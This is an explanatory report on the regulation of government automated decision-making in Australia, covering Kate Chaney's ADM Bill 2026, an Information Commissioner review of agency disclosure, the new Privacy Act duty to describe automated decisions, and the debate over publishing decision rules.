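In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), Kate Chaney MP argues that the government repairs one system at a time, and only after public pressure. She says the recent change in aged care covers only "clearly incorrect" cases and would not prevent the same problem at Centrelink or in the NDIS. She also reports that more than 80% of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with government using automated systems to make decisions about them. She consulted people in her own electorate, so the figure may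 not reflect national opinion. The failures in welfare, aged care and jobseeker payments are stronger evidence for the bill than the survey.

Monique Ryan, another independent, seconded the bill, and groups representing older and disabled people called for stronger safeguards, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). Chaney accepts that automation can make routine decisions faster and more consistent, and give officials more time for complex ones.

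The bill had its first and second readings on the day Chaney introduced it, and OPAX records no later stage. It cannot pass the House without Labor's votes. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). A spokesperson for Rowland said the department was still consulting to make sure its framework was "appropriate, effective, and durable".

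### Telling people that a program decided

Agencies can disclose what they automate before a general law is in place. Freedom of information law already requires them to publish the rules and policies they use to make decisions about the public. The Information Commissioner reviewed the websites of 23 agencies in October 2025, and only four disclosed that they automated decisions. Nine others mentioned automation in the information they must publish but did not confirm that they used it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The other ten did not mention it there.

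The review covered agencies with legal authority to automate, so some of those that disclosed no automation may not have been using any. The Commissioner, Elizabeth Tydd, recommended that every authorised agency say whether it automates decisions, which kinds it automates, and what principles it follows.

The duty to describe automated decisions in privacy policies, which starts on 10 December 2026, applies to agencies and companies that the Privacy Act covers if three conditions hold, as Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More* explains:

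- they have arranged for a program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it;
- the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests, for better or worse;
- the program uses that person's personal information.

The policy must also describe the kinds of personal information the program uses. The duty can apply even if an official makes the final decision. In May 2026 the Commissioner's office asked for views on difficult examples, including generative AI that recommends whether someone is eligible for aged care, according to IDM's *OAIC Opens Seeks Input on Automated Decision-Making* (2026).

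The duty does not require a notice with each decision, so people will have to find and read the privacy policy. The policy also does not have to explain the program's rules. If the duty had applied to Robodebt, the department would have had to disclose that a program used tax records to raise debts, but not that it averaged people's income. The government is considering a further right to ask for meaningful information about how a program reached a decision.

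The Attorney-General's Department is cautious about publishing rules in full, because people might use them to commit fraud or attack a system. Carney replies that transparency about automation in welfare should be unqualified. The department's concern is reasonable for the checks that detect false claims, but weaker for the rules that determine what someone is entitled to. Publishing Robodebt's averaging rule, for example, would probably not have helped anyone cheat.
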